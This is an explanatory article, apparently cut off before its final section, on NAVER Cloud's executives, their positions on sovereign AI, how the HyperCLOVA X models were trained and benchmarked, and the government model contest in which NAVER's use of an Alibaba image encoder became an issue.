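# The leadership of NAVER Cloud and the HyperCLOVA X models

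## NAVER Cloud and the people who lead its AI work

NAVER runs South Korea's largest internet portal, which combines search with shopping, payments, maps and news. NAVER Cloud is the subsidiary that operates the group's data centres, rents computing to companies and public bodies, and develops its AI models, the HyperCLOVA X family. Its own data centres, both called GAK, are in Chuncheon, where one opened in 2013, and Sejong, where the other started operating in November 2023 with 135 megawatts of supply capacity and room to double it, according to 최 (2026) in *류준석 네이버클라우드 기술리더 "GPU 확보 다음은 효율적 운영·확장"*.

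The AI work moved into NAVER Cloud at the start of 2023, when CLOVA, until then an in-house company of NAVER, joined the subsidiary. The reporter Yuri Choi wrote at the time, in *Naver Cloud to Lead Global Growth Under Sole CEO Kim Yuwon*, that the Papago translation service, the office suite NAVER Works and the Whale browser joined with it. HyperCLOVA X came out that August. NAVER's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and its chairman, the founder Lee Hae-jin, rank above the subsidiary, but it is hard to say how closely they direct it. NAVER Cloud has its own board, which chose its current chief executive, and the announcements of his appointment describe no reporting line to Choi or Lee.

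A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, translate and answer questions. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further without the developer's help. Sovereign AI is the goal of a country being able to build and run AI under its own control. People who share this goal disagree about what has to be domestic: the chips, the data centres, the weights, or only the authority to decide how the system runs. NAVER Cloud's executives have given more than one answer.

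### Kim Yu-won, chief executive

Kim Yu-won, a statistician, took all three of his degrees in the subject at Seoul National University and joined NAVER, then called NHN, in 2006. Apart from a spell as an executive at NHN Entertainment, he spent the next sixteen years running the data information centre, business data, the data insight centre and finally data for the whole company. Kang lists these posts in *Naver Cloud Transitions to Co-CEO System with Park Won-gi and Kim Yoo-won*, which reports Kim's appointment as co-chief executive with Park Won-gi from September 2022. On 30 December 2022 the board made Kim sole chief executive and moved Park to business development in the Asia-Pacific region. CLOVA joined NAVER Cloud within days of that decision, so Kim is the only person to have run the company alone since it became the group's AI developer.

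Kim made his case for sovereign AI in three speeches in 2025, and the argument changed a little with the audience. In March, at the chipmaker NVIDIA's annual GTC conference in San Jose, he argued that countries and companies need their own AI capability to solve their own problems. Naver (2025) gave his examples in a press release: CLOVA CareCall, which phones elderly people who live alone, and AI systems for the Bank of Korea and for Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state operator of the country's reactors. A central bank and a nuclear operator have obvious reasons to keep their data and systems in the country. CareCall is weaker support for sovereign AI, because it shows that a model with good Korean is useful to Koreans, and a foreign developer could in principle supply one. Naver also announced in the release that it planned to sell sovereign AI in Southeast Asia with NVIDIA and to have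 successful cases there within the year.

Kim was blunter in Seoul a month later. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*, he told a company meetup on 23 April that sovereign AI was "not just a marketing term but an inevitable trend of the times", and that South Korea was almost the only country besides the United States and China able to build it. KT, a Korean telecoms company with a cloud business, had announced that it would develop sovereign AI with Microsoft. Kim called it absurd to import foreign technology and rebrand it as sovereign, and added that a nation whose fate depends on an order from the US president does not have sovereignty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted South Korea to relax its rules on physically separate networks so that they could sell more cloud services to public bodies. Kim said that asking the country to lower its standards was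 "crossing the line".

Kim's argument rests mainly on his remark about the US president. A government can order its companies to cut off a foreign customer, which is a risk for any country whose hospitals or ministries run on those companies' models, whoever points it out. The argument also applies to NAVER's reliance on chips from NVIDIA, another American company, though Kim did not take it that far. In November 2025, at NAVER's conference DAN25, he discussed an agreement to obtain 60,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors and said that even this number would not be enough. Asked about the dependence, he replied that firms everywhere were trying to reduce it and that NAVER Cloud was testing chips from FuriosaAI, a Korean designer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud*. He also mentioned Intel and AMD as possibilities, which would spread the dependence among American suppliers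 without ending it. His keynote that day presented "Sovereign AI 2.0", meaning specialised models for particular industries, built by a company that knows the country's language, data and industrial structure.

NAVER Cloud has a large commercial interest in the sovereignty argument. KT competes with it, and the network rules that Kim defended hold back NAVER Cloud's three biggest foreign rivals in the public-sector market. Kim said he released model weights at the April meetup to strengthen the Korean ecosystem, but their licence barred competitors above a certain size. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to watch whether the definition of sovereignty changes with the company's position.

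It had changed by October 2026, when Bae Seong-jun, an executive at NAVER Cloud, defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, operate and change the whole system by domestic decision. Foreign chips and models are acceptable under this definition, provided that someone in South Korea decides where the data sits, which security policy applies, and who may change the service or its price. Bae argued that hardly any country can supply every layer itself, and that running a cloud takes the longest to learn. 최 (2026), in *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*, reports a subsequent request for the government to buy more cloud services on multi-year contracts, because private customers tend to prefer foreign providers. Bae's slides put the foreign share of the Korean market for rented infrastructure at 62.1% in 2021. They also showed the interior ministry's budget for moving public systems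 to the cloud falling from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026.

Bae's definition is arguably more workable, since a country of South Korea's size could meet it. But it is hard to reconcile with what Kim said about KT, because a Korean operator that runs Microsoft's technology and keeps control over how it runs might well pass Bae's test. Between the two statements, in January 2026, the science ministry removed NAVER Cloud from its contest for domestic models in a dispute over foreign components. Both definitions require a domestic cloud operator, which is the role NAVER Cloud sells.

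Kim still holds the post. He spoke as chief executive on 3 November 2026 at an army conference on modelling and simulation in Daejeon, where he urged the military to adopt proven private technology quickly while keeping control of it, according to 이데일리's *네이버클라우드 “국방 AI, 빠른 실증·구독형 인프라 필요”* (2026). In September he had given a keynote at a cybersecurity summit run by the National Intelligence Service and a state research institute, where he said his company spends more than 40 billion won a year on security and has over a hundred security staff. NAVER Cloud also leads the consortium for a government-backed AI model specialised in security, according to 방's *네이버클라우드 "보안에 연간 400억 투자...앞으로 더 늘릴 것"* (2026).

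### Sung Nako, head of technology

Sung Nako is responsible for the models themselves. His title has varied, partly because translations differ. In one April 2025 article, The Asia Business Daily used two titles for him, chief technology officer and head of hyperscale AI technology ("hyperscale AI" is the Korean industry's phrase for very large models). By that August he was executive vice president and head of hyperscale AI. In September 2026 his title was 기술총괄, head of technology, which names no single product and may cover more than HyperCLOVA X. Little is on record about his earlier career. Neither his long interview of August 2025 nor the 2026 coverage of him confirms the account that he came to AI from game development.

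At the April 2025 meetup, Sung said that NAVER used HyperCLOVA X in about 300 projects a year. About 40% of them ran on versions with three billion weights or fewer, he said, because a small model that does the job is cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, had listed a model from LG AI Research as South Korea's only major one. Sung said that NAVER had complained about the omission, but admitted that the company had neglected to publish technical reports.

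He sees sovereign AI as an export business. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Sung Nakho, Executive Vice President of Naver Cloud*, he said South Korea now sells nuclear plants and weapons abroad, which was once unimaginable. He said it could also sell AI to countries that do not want to depend on the United States or on big corporations, and named Thailand and Saudi Arabia as governments already working with NAVER Cloud. In South Korea, he wanted a marketplace for other companies' AI agents, modelled on Smart Store, NAVER's service for small online sellers. He said the direction of government policy "aligns with our business portfolio".

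In particular, he wanted the government to loosen its rules on data. He said that Chinese factories make their workers wear smart glasses and record everything that happens, and that without data there is no AI. This is an odd example to use in favour of deregulation, since the factories have plenty of data because their workers have no say.

At a seminar in Seoul on trustworthy defence AI in September 2026, Sung proposed connecting the AI in drones and robots with the AI in command systems. The command system would combine information from the field, reach a judgement and send the result back to the units. 김 (2026) reports in *성낙호 네이버클라우드 총괄 "국방 AI, 개별 적용 넘어 군 전체 '전력 지능화'"* that Sung wants AI to do what it can without human involvement and people to make the final judgement. Sung added that safety should not slow the AI down.

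That rule is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the system he described, AI would also pick out what commanders need to see from the reports of sentries and sensors. A person who makes the final decision from a selection nobody has checked has only limited control, and Sung objects to checking at every stage precisely because it takes time. In the reported remarks, he did not say which decisions are important enough to need a human.

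He also advised the defence ministry to send its requirements to the science ministry early, so that developers could build military functions into the government's foundation models. He compared this with early education and argued that it would save the cost of retraining a general model later. By then, the science ministry had dropped his company from the contest that produces those models.

### Ha Jung-woo, from NAVER to the presidential office

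Ha Jung-woo was for years the best-known public face of NAVER's AI. He comes from Busan and holds a doctorate in computer science from Seoul National University. He joined NAVER Labs, the company's research arm, in 2015, led CLOVA AI Research from 2017, became head of NAVER AI Lab in October 2020 and later ran the AI Innovation Center at NAVER Cloud. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* reports that he sometimes appeared at more than 40 seminars and lectures in a month, and quotes an industry source who credited him with putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda.

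Some newspapers call Ha the architect of HyperCLOVA X, while others write that he contributed to its launch. The second description seems safer because Sung headed the model work by 2025 and Ha's lab was responsible for longer-term research.

Ha wanted the government to secure AI processors and give them to domestic companies, which would in return release Korean language models openly for others to build on. Unlike Kim, he put some weight on diplomacy. A week before President Lee Jae-myung named him senior presidential secretary for AI on 15 June 2025, he wrote that South Korea could not become an AI power by domestic effort alone and should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence. The Korea Times (2025) reported these views when he was appointed.

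The post was new, and its holder oversees the government's AI policy, including investment in infrastructure, and reports to the president's chief of staff for policy. Ha's tasks included a national AI computing centre, 100 trillion won of AI investment and a place for South Korea among the world's top three AI powers. The senior secretary plans and coordinates the programmes that the science ministry runs.

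Ha held the job for ten months. He offered his resignation on 27 April 2026, a day after the leader of the ruling Democratic Party asked him to stand for parliament in the Busan Buk-gu Gap by-election. 김 (2026) notes in *하정우 AI수석, 靑 떠난다…부산 북갑 출마 임박* that Ha's last engagement, the same afternoon, was the president's meeting with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The presidential office had been reluctant to let him go. On 3 June, Ha lost by 41.26% to 42.96% to Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative People Power Party who ran as an independent. Jane Han (2026) reported in *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory* that the margin was 1,382 votes.

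On 31 August 2026 Ha returned to government as standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. President Lee chairs the committee, so Ha is its second-in-command. The post had been empty since May, when the previous vice-chair also left to run in a by-election. Ha says the committee sets long-term strategy and settles disputes between ministries. At his first press conference he put security near the top of his priorities, citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found software flaws unnoticed for 27 years. *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"* (최 and 안, 2026) reports that the committee was already trying out a permanent system for reporting and repairing such flaws.

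### Former NAVER people in government

On 23 June 2025, eight days after Ha's first appointment, the president nominated Han Seong-sook as minister for small businesses and startups. She had been NAVER's chief executive from 2017 to 2022 and was still an adviser to the company. Some observers predicted that particular firms would benefit. The worry was concrete because the government was about to spend heavily on processors, data centres and models, all of which NAVER Cloud sells. By August the company had also taken on supplying processors to other companies under a government rental scheme, as The Asia Business Daily noted in its interview with Sung.

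A presidential official replied that the country had to discard the notion that the government was favouring specific companies, and that hiring from the private sector was an extraordinary measure to revive the economy. As quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive Appointments*, the official mentioned no recusal or other safeguard and gave critics no reason to drop the concern. A better defence would have been that the president also named Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister the same day. That appointment is evidence against a plot to favour NAVER, though it also put a former executive of one contestant in charge of the ministry that ran the model contest.

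The dispute returned in June 2026, when the president nominated Han Seong-sook for prime minister. 이데일리's *국가 AI전략 중심축 '네이버 사단'이 떴다* (2026) described a "NAVER division" at the centre of national AI strategy. Han Dong-hoon, who had just beaten Ha in Busan, wrote on Facebook that the choice of a former NAVER chief was highly inappropriate and asked whether it was repayment for a bribe, according to 한 (2026), in *한동훈 "네이버 대표 출신 총리 임명 부적절…뇌물공여 보은인가"*. He was alluding to the Seongnam FC case, about corporate sponsorship of a football club while Lee was mayor of Seongnam. This is an opponent's allegation, and Lee denies wrongdoing in the case. By the eve of her hearing, the People Power Party was also criticising Han Seong-sook over her ownership of several homes and a leak of personal data from a startup programme. *한성숙 청문회 D-2, 野 "지명 철회" 총공세…與 "무리한 주장"* (김, 남 and 홍, 2026) reports that the Democratic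 Party dismissed these complaints as unreasonable.

Ha's return drew a separate complaint from the People Power Party. On 20 June, while his appointment to the committee was still under consideration, the party demanded that the president withdraw a "revolving door" appointment that made light of the public, as reported in 이데일리's *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 검토에…국힘 "국민 우습게 아는 회전문 인사"* (2026). In Korean politics the phrase usually means that a president keeps reappointing the same insiders, rather than that people move between industry and government. That fits Ha's case, since he had left one government post, lost an election, and was in line for another post within three weeks. The nearest thing to a reply came from an unnamed industry source, who told 장 (2026), in *하정우, 국가AI전략위로…李정부 AI 삼각축 재편 마무리*, that Ha understood both the technology and the government's strategy, and that his return would restore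 continuity disrupted by the elections. This is a reasonable case for his competence, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reappointing insiders.

Any real conflict of interest would depend on whether Ha helped judge the model contest. He helped draw up the policy on domestic foundation models while in the presidential office, and he was still there in January 2026 when the science ministry, which ran the contest, removed his former employer, NAVER Cloud. Public records don't show whether he had a role in the judging or formally stood aside. NAVER Cloud's removal makes favouritism towards it hard to argue in this case.

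## How the HyperCLOVA X models are built and how well they perform

NAVER's first large Korean model, HyperCLOVA, came out in 2021 and followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. It had 82 billion weights (parameters), and NAVER trained it on 560 billion tokens of mainly Korean text, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring* (2021). A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.

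NAVER announced HyperCLOVA X in February 2023 and released it that August. At the announcement, Sung Nako said the model had been trained on 6,500 times as much Korean data as ChatGPT. The press release from NAVER (2023) gives no basis for this ratio, and OpenAI does not publish the amount of Korean data used to train ChatGPT, which is needed to check it.

After that, NAVER worked mostly on lowering costs. HyperCLOVA X DASH, released in April 2024, handled simpler tasks at a fifth of the earlier model's cost. In August 2024 NAVER released a version that could read images. In February 2025 it replaced its flagship with a model 40% smaller. NAVER reported that the new model did better on all 19 benchmarks tested and cost less than half as much to run.

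The first SEED models, whose weights outsiders can download, came out in April 2025 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. NAVER counted more than 500,000 downloads within a month. THINK followed in June 2025. It was the first HyperCLOVA X model built for reasoning, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In July, NAVER Cloud's *A new seed grows in the AI ecosystem* (2025) introduced SEED Think, an open reasoning model. On 29 December 2025, NAVER Cloud released two more open models, SEED 32B Think and SEED 8B Omni, with 32 and 8 billion weights, as its first results in the government's model contest.

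NAVER has never published the size of the HyperCLOVA X flagship or of THINK, but its technical reports give more detail on how the team trains the models.

### Text, tokens and pre-training

About a third of the original HyperCLOVA X training data was Korean, another third was text in other languages (mostly English), and the rest was computer code, according to *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024). The reports on later models describe a mixture of Korean and English without giving the proportion of each.

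Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Korean attaches grammatical endings to word stems, so one noun has many forms, and a tokenizer designed for English breaks these into many small fragments. NAVER trained its own tokenizer on Korean stems and endings, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Korean documents in the team's sample averaged 676 tokens, compared with 1,420 using GPT-4's tokenizer. Because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, this about halves the computation needed to process Korean, and twice as much text fits into the model's context window. Code took somewhat more tokens than with GPT-4's tokenizer. For 32B Think, the team instead took an open OpenAI tokenizer and replaced its rules for Korean with NAVER's own.

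Good Korean text is scarce, and the team discards most of what it collects. In a sample of the data for THINK, two rounds of filtering left 1.36% of the documents. Nearly 20% of blog posts remained, but only 0.27% of general web pages, according to *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). NAVER used its existing models to rewrite documents and generate new ones to fill gaps in subjects such as law, education and history. The team also had to adapt its filters to Korean. A scorer that worked for English educational text kept rejecting Korean game guides, reviews and travel guides, which are useful to a company that runs a search portal. The team trained a Korean scorer, which raised accuracy on NAVER's own test documents from 73.5% to 90.9%.

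Pre-training is the phase in which the model learns to predict the next token. THINK trained on 6 trillion tokens, in passages of up to 8,000 tokens, and then on another trillion tokens of better and more specialised text. In a final stage, the team lengthened the passages to 128,000 tokens so that the model could work with long documents. The first stage for 32B Think also used 6 trillion tokens, more than ten times the total for HyperCLOVA in 2021. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that over three further stages, general text fell from 79.4% of the data to 17%, while code, mathematics and examples of instructions with answers grew to make up the rest.

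### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The team then trains it on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For tasks in which 32B Think had to write and run code, the team kept only attempts that passed every test, and left the debugging steps in them.

In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. For the 2024 models, people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and HyperCLOVA X learned to give answers that the second model scored highly. This made answers longer and sometimes repetitive, so the team added corrections for both problems.

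THINK also learned from problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem several times. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training method compares each reward *r* with the group's average:

advantage of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the two that worked. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team therefore removed problems that were too easy or too hard, both before training and during it as the model improved.

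The same method works less well on long tasks. During 32B Think's training on software engineering, an average attempt took 37,000 tokens and 40 turns, and few attempts succeeded. The team doubled the number of attempts in each group from 8 to 16, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds.

The team found that training THINK on human preferences after the reasoning phase slightly weakened its reasoning, so they mixed the two kinds of training in every batch. The preference model scored only THINK's final answers, not its written reasoning. The team did the same with 32B Think.

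### Images, and the omnimodal design

32B Think processes images through an encoder, a separate network that divides each image into small patches and produces vectors (lists of numbers) that describe them. An adapter, in this case a single linear layer, converts each of these into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the format the language model uses for a text token. The image vectors then join those for the user's words in one sequence, and the language model processes them all through the same 72 layers.

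NAVER Cloud took the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This choice later caused problems for NAVER Cloud in the government contest. The company trained the encoder further, together with the rest of the model, to recognise Korean landmarks and dense Korean print. It also limited image resolution, which cut training costs by about 53%.

This way of building a model requires less training because the language model has already learned a great deal from text before image training begins. The drawback is that the model's scores on text gradually fell as image training went on, even though the team kept mixing text examples into most of it. The developers concluded that adding one kind of input after another has a structural limit, and said they had trained 8B Omni differently for that reason.

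Sung had argued publicly for such "omnimodal" models, which take in and produce text, images and sound. The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"... Naver Cloud Targets On-Site AX with "Omnimodal"* reports that he compared a text-only model to a brain that has read books but never seen, heard or touched anything. He gave the example of charts used in factories and offices. A text model needs separate software to convert them into words, which costs money and loses part of the meaning. Sung also argued that making a model bigger helps only in the areas its data covers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'Omni Model'*, he wanted to collect undigitised material from daily life and data about local geography before scaling up.

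These are good reasons to build a model that can process images and audio, but they don't determine how to train it. 32B Think can also read charts, though its encoder was added late. The argument for training these abilities together rests on the risk that a model will forget earlier skills when new ones are added later.

8B Omni represents images and sounds partly as tokens. One component reduces an image to a 27-by-27 grid of tokens, and another turns speech into 25 tokens a second. The team added these tokens to the model's vocabulary, so the model can predict the next piece of an image in the same way as the next word. Separate decoders turn the tokens back into pixels or sound. The tokens lose fine detail, so the model also has encoders like the one in 32B Think for image and audio input.

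The team first trained 8B Omni's language model on text alone, according to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), although press accounts describe 8B Omni as trained on text, images and audio from the outset. The team then froze most of the language model while training the new codes, before training all the weights on a mixture of 20% text, 65% images and 15% audio. That mixed stage used 2.3 trillion tokens, and a later one, with the image encoder attached, used another 1.5 trillion. Although the joint training was very large, it started from a finished text model, as it did for 32B Think, so the two designs differ less than the word "native" in the publicity suggests.

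The results are encouraging, but they don't show that joint training is the cause. On KMMLU-Pro, a hard test of professional knowledge in Korean, 8B Omni scored 64.9, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, a model of similar size, scored 31.1. NAVER also used much more carefully chosen Korean data, which could explain the gap by itself. Isolating the effect of joint training would require training the same model with and without it on the same data.

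The model's speech results were mixed. In a listening test with 30 people, its Korean voice scored 4.22 out of 5, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.20, but its English voice scored 3.94 against Gemini's 4.44. Its word error rate on recordings of spontaneous Korean speech was 33%, the lowest of the models compared.

### Results on Korean tests

The team relies on a few Korean benchmarks. KMMLU has 35,030 expert-level multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects. HAE-RAE covers vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading, CLIcK tests knowledge of Korean culture and language, and KoBALT tests grammar and other aspects of linguistics. The first HyperCLOVA X scored 53.4 on KMMLU, compared with 40.3 for Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. On TriviaQA, an English quiz, it scored 63.6 and LLaMA 2 scored 75.6. The team attributed the lower score to a lack of knowledge of Western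 culture, a predictable result of the emphasis on Korean.

THINK scored 69.7 on KMMLU, against 63.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Kim (2025), in *Looking at Naver's reasoning AI report card... "Outperforms Alibaba and LG"*, judged that THINK dominated in Korean and fell slightly short in mathematics and coding. The test conditions may have helped THINK, because where the team ran rival models itself, it stopped their reasoning at 4,096 tokens, which disadvantages models that tend to reason at length.

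For 32B Think, the team ran all the tests itself. The closest rivals were EXAONE 4.0 from LG AI Research, which handles only text, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The last row shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test in English.

| Test | 32B Think | EXAONE 4.0 32B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 71.3 | 75.2 | 47.4 (72.1) |
| KoBALT | 50.6 | 48.3 | 21.1 (39.1) |
| CLIcK | 75.2 | 73.1 | 62.4 (72.3) |
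| HAE-RAE | 87.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 (72.9) |
| MMLU | 87.7 | 89.9 | 71.5 (89.5) |

The lead on HAE-RAE is large whichever scores are used, but the other results are closer than the developers suggest. They write that their model beats EXAONE on most Korean tests except KoBALT, but by their own numbers it wins on KoBALT and loses on KMMLU. The choice between the two sets of scores for Qwen3-VL affects the comparison even more. A program searched each response for the answer and marked the response wrong if it found none, so the lower scores probably reflect answers in an unexpected format. On the scores in brackets, Qwen3-VL is slightly ahead on KMMLU and close behind on CLIcK.

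NAVER Cloud publicized the model's results on the CSAT, the college entrance exam, more than any others. It announced that 32B Think had earned the top grade in Korean, mathematics, English and Korean history, with perfect scores in the last two, and stressed that the model could work from photographs of the questions. The technical report covers only mathematics, where the model scored between 89 and 92 depending on the elective, above estimated cut-offs of 85 to 87 for the top 4% of candidates. The model answered every question 64 times and submitted the most common answer. It also received some questions as text when the picture did not matter. The scores therefore reflect what the model can do with plenty of computing more than how it would perform for a user who asks once.

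In an earlier, harder test of reading from images, the team gave 206 mathematics and science questions from the same exam series, all as pictures, to a version of THINK with an image encoder. It got 46.4% right, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 50.9% for o1. THINK scored 21.7% with its reasoning switched off, so most of the difficulty lay in working out the answer after reading the question.

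### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines about ten benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. On 30 December 2025 it gave 32B Think a score of 44, second among Korean models. Motif Technologies' model scored 45, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 43 and Upstage's Solar Pro 2 scored 38, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared the top score of 73, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Second place in Korea was not much of a distinction, since 32B Think was one point from the Korean models directly above and below it, and it trailed the two leaders by 29 points.

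32B Think did best at using tools to help a simulated telecoms customer, with 87%. That score calls for some caution because results depend a good deal on which model plays the customer. In NAVER's own runs of the test, 32B Think scored 65.1 with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3 with GPT-5.1.

The score of 44 is not comparable with the scores of today's leading models. Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* lists the same model at 23.7 in March 2026, and Opper's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* gives 11.4 on a version of the index that Artificial Analysis has since replaced. The model's results on the individual tests hardly changed, so the index's scale must have changed. The model's rank in Opper's list, 263rd of 526, is more informative.

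SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that Motif 3 is by far the best Korean model, leading Upstage by 10 points on the index. Motif, which built the model, has fewer than 30 people and 768 of NVIDIA's B200 processors. Kim Yu-won had said that 60,000 Blackwell processors would not be enough for NAVER. His company also needs processors for its cloud customers and its own services, but Motif's result makes it harder to blame a model's quality on a shortage of chips.

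### The planned model with 500 billion weights

In June 2026 NAVER Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X model with 500 billion weights, more than fifteen times the size of 32B Think. The company planned to compete with Chinese models in the second half of the year on performance relative to token cost, according to 현 (2026) in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*. This measure matters more as customers run AI agents for hours, because every step uses tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash then had the highest weekly use on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Six of the ten most used models there were Chinese, and none was Korean.

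V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, so NAVER Cloud has chosen a difficult task. A larger model normally costs more per token, but it can still be better value if it finishes a job in fewer tokens or uses only some of its weights for each token.

There was no sign of a release by early November 2026. On 30 October a NAVER representative told ZDNet Korea that the company was still improving HyperCLOVA X and increasing its number of weights. In the meantime NAVER had released more specialised models: one for its AI search service, and SEED 4B, a small omnimodal model for drones and military vehicles. According to ZDNet Korea, the government-backed security project that NAVER Cloud leads is to produce still larger models, of around 700 billion weights, based on HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE.

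NAVER Cloud is also getting help from NVIDIA, its chip supplier. Jonathan Cohen, an NVIDIA vice-president, said in Seoul on 9 November that NAVER Cloud was combining the data and training techniques of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, with Korean and company data. iNews24 reports that the results will go into HyperCLOVA X. NAVER Cloud can still train its models from scratch, starting from random weights, but more of the data and techniques will come from an American company.

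## The government contest and NAVER Cloud's removal in January 2026

The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project is a contest for AI models developed in South Korea. The science ministry announced it in June 2025, partly to protect the country in case American or Chinese companies raised their prices or withdrew access. Fifteen consortia applied. In August the ministry chose five, led respectively by NAVER Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to the games company NCSoft. Their models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models abroad. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams about every six months and drop one each time, until two remained at the end of 2026. Those two would receive support through 2027.

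The government supplied processors, data and money for recruitment. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that for the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 processors from SK Telecom and NAVER and passed them to the other three teams. NAVER therefore earned rent from a contest in which its subsidiary was competing. The government also spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts. It offered each team about $2 million more to buy its own data and $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) gives 1.46 trillion won, nearly three times as much.

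The first round was scored out of 100 points. Benchmarks counted for 40: 20 for a set of 13 international tests, 10 for tests by a state agency, and 10 for five tests that compared each team with the foreign model it had chosen as its target. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points after studying the technical reports and training logs. Another 49 AI professionals, including heads of start-ups, awarded up to 25 after trying out websites running on the models. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that the ministry worked out this method with the teams.

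### The encoder from Alibaba

In early January 2026, developers circulated an analysis of the encoder in HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the part that turns images into vectors for the language model. They had compared its weights with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. Lee reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists *a* and *b* of equal length, it is

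(*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ². The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites.

Suppose a tiny network has the weights (2, −1, 3, 1), and further training changes them to (2.1, −0.9, 3, 1.2). The top of the fraction is 4.2 + 0.9 + 9 + 1.2 = 15.3. The two lengths are about 3.87 and 3.96, so the similarity is 0.998. A network trained separately might have the weights (1, 3, −1, 2). Its similarity to the first is −2/15, or −0.13.

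Two unrelated networks with only four weights each could match by luck, but this quickly becomes implausible as the number of weights grows. The similarity of two random lists of *n* weights centred on zero is typically about 1/√*n*, which is about 0.00004 for 600 million weights, a plausible number for an encoder of this kind. Training does not make separate networks converge on the same list either. The units in a layer can be in any order without changing what the network does, so even two networks that had learned exactly the same task would hold their weights in different positions. A similarity of 99.51% therefore means that one encoder started from the other's weights.

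Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated lists if their numbers are all positive and similar in size. Days earlier, another critic had accused Upstage of copying a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI because the two models had similar layer-norm values, a small set of numbers that scale signals inside a network. These values normally start at 1 and stay positive. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although their ups and downs don't match. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −0.65. Upstage opened its training logs to public inspection on 2 January, and the accuser apologised. In NAVER's case, the Pearson correlation was high too, and the company acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder.

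Press accounts disagree on the Qwen version. Several name "Qwen 2.4", but NAVER's paper *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* identifies the source as Qwen2.5-VL. The *hyperclovax vision v2* page in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, also gives Qwen2.5.

The accounts also differ on whether NAVER used a foreign audio encoder. NAVER did use one in 8B Omni. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* describes taking an audio encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, itself based on OpenAI's Whisper, and leaving its weights unchanged. The team also reused other developers' tokenizers for images and speech. It is less certain whether 32B Think used a foreign audio encoder, because NAVER advertised the model as able to handle voice but its technical report describes only text and images.

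### The decision

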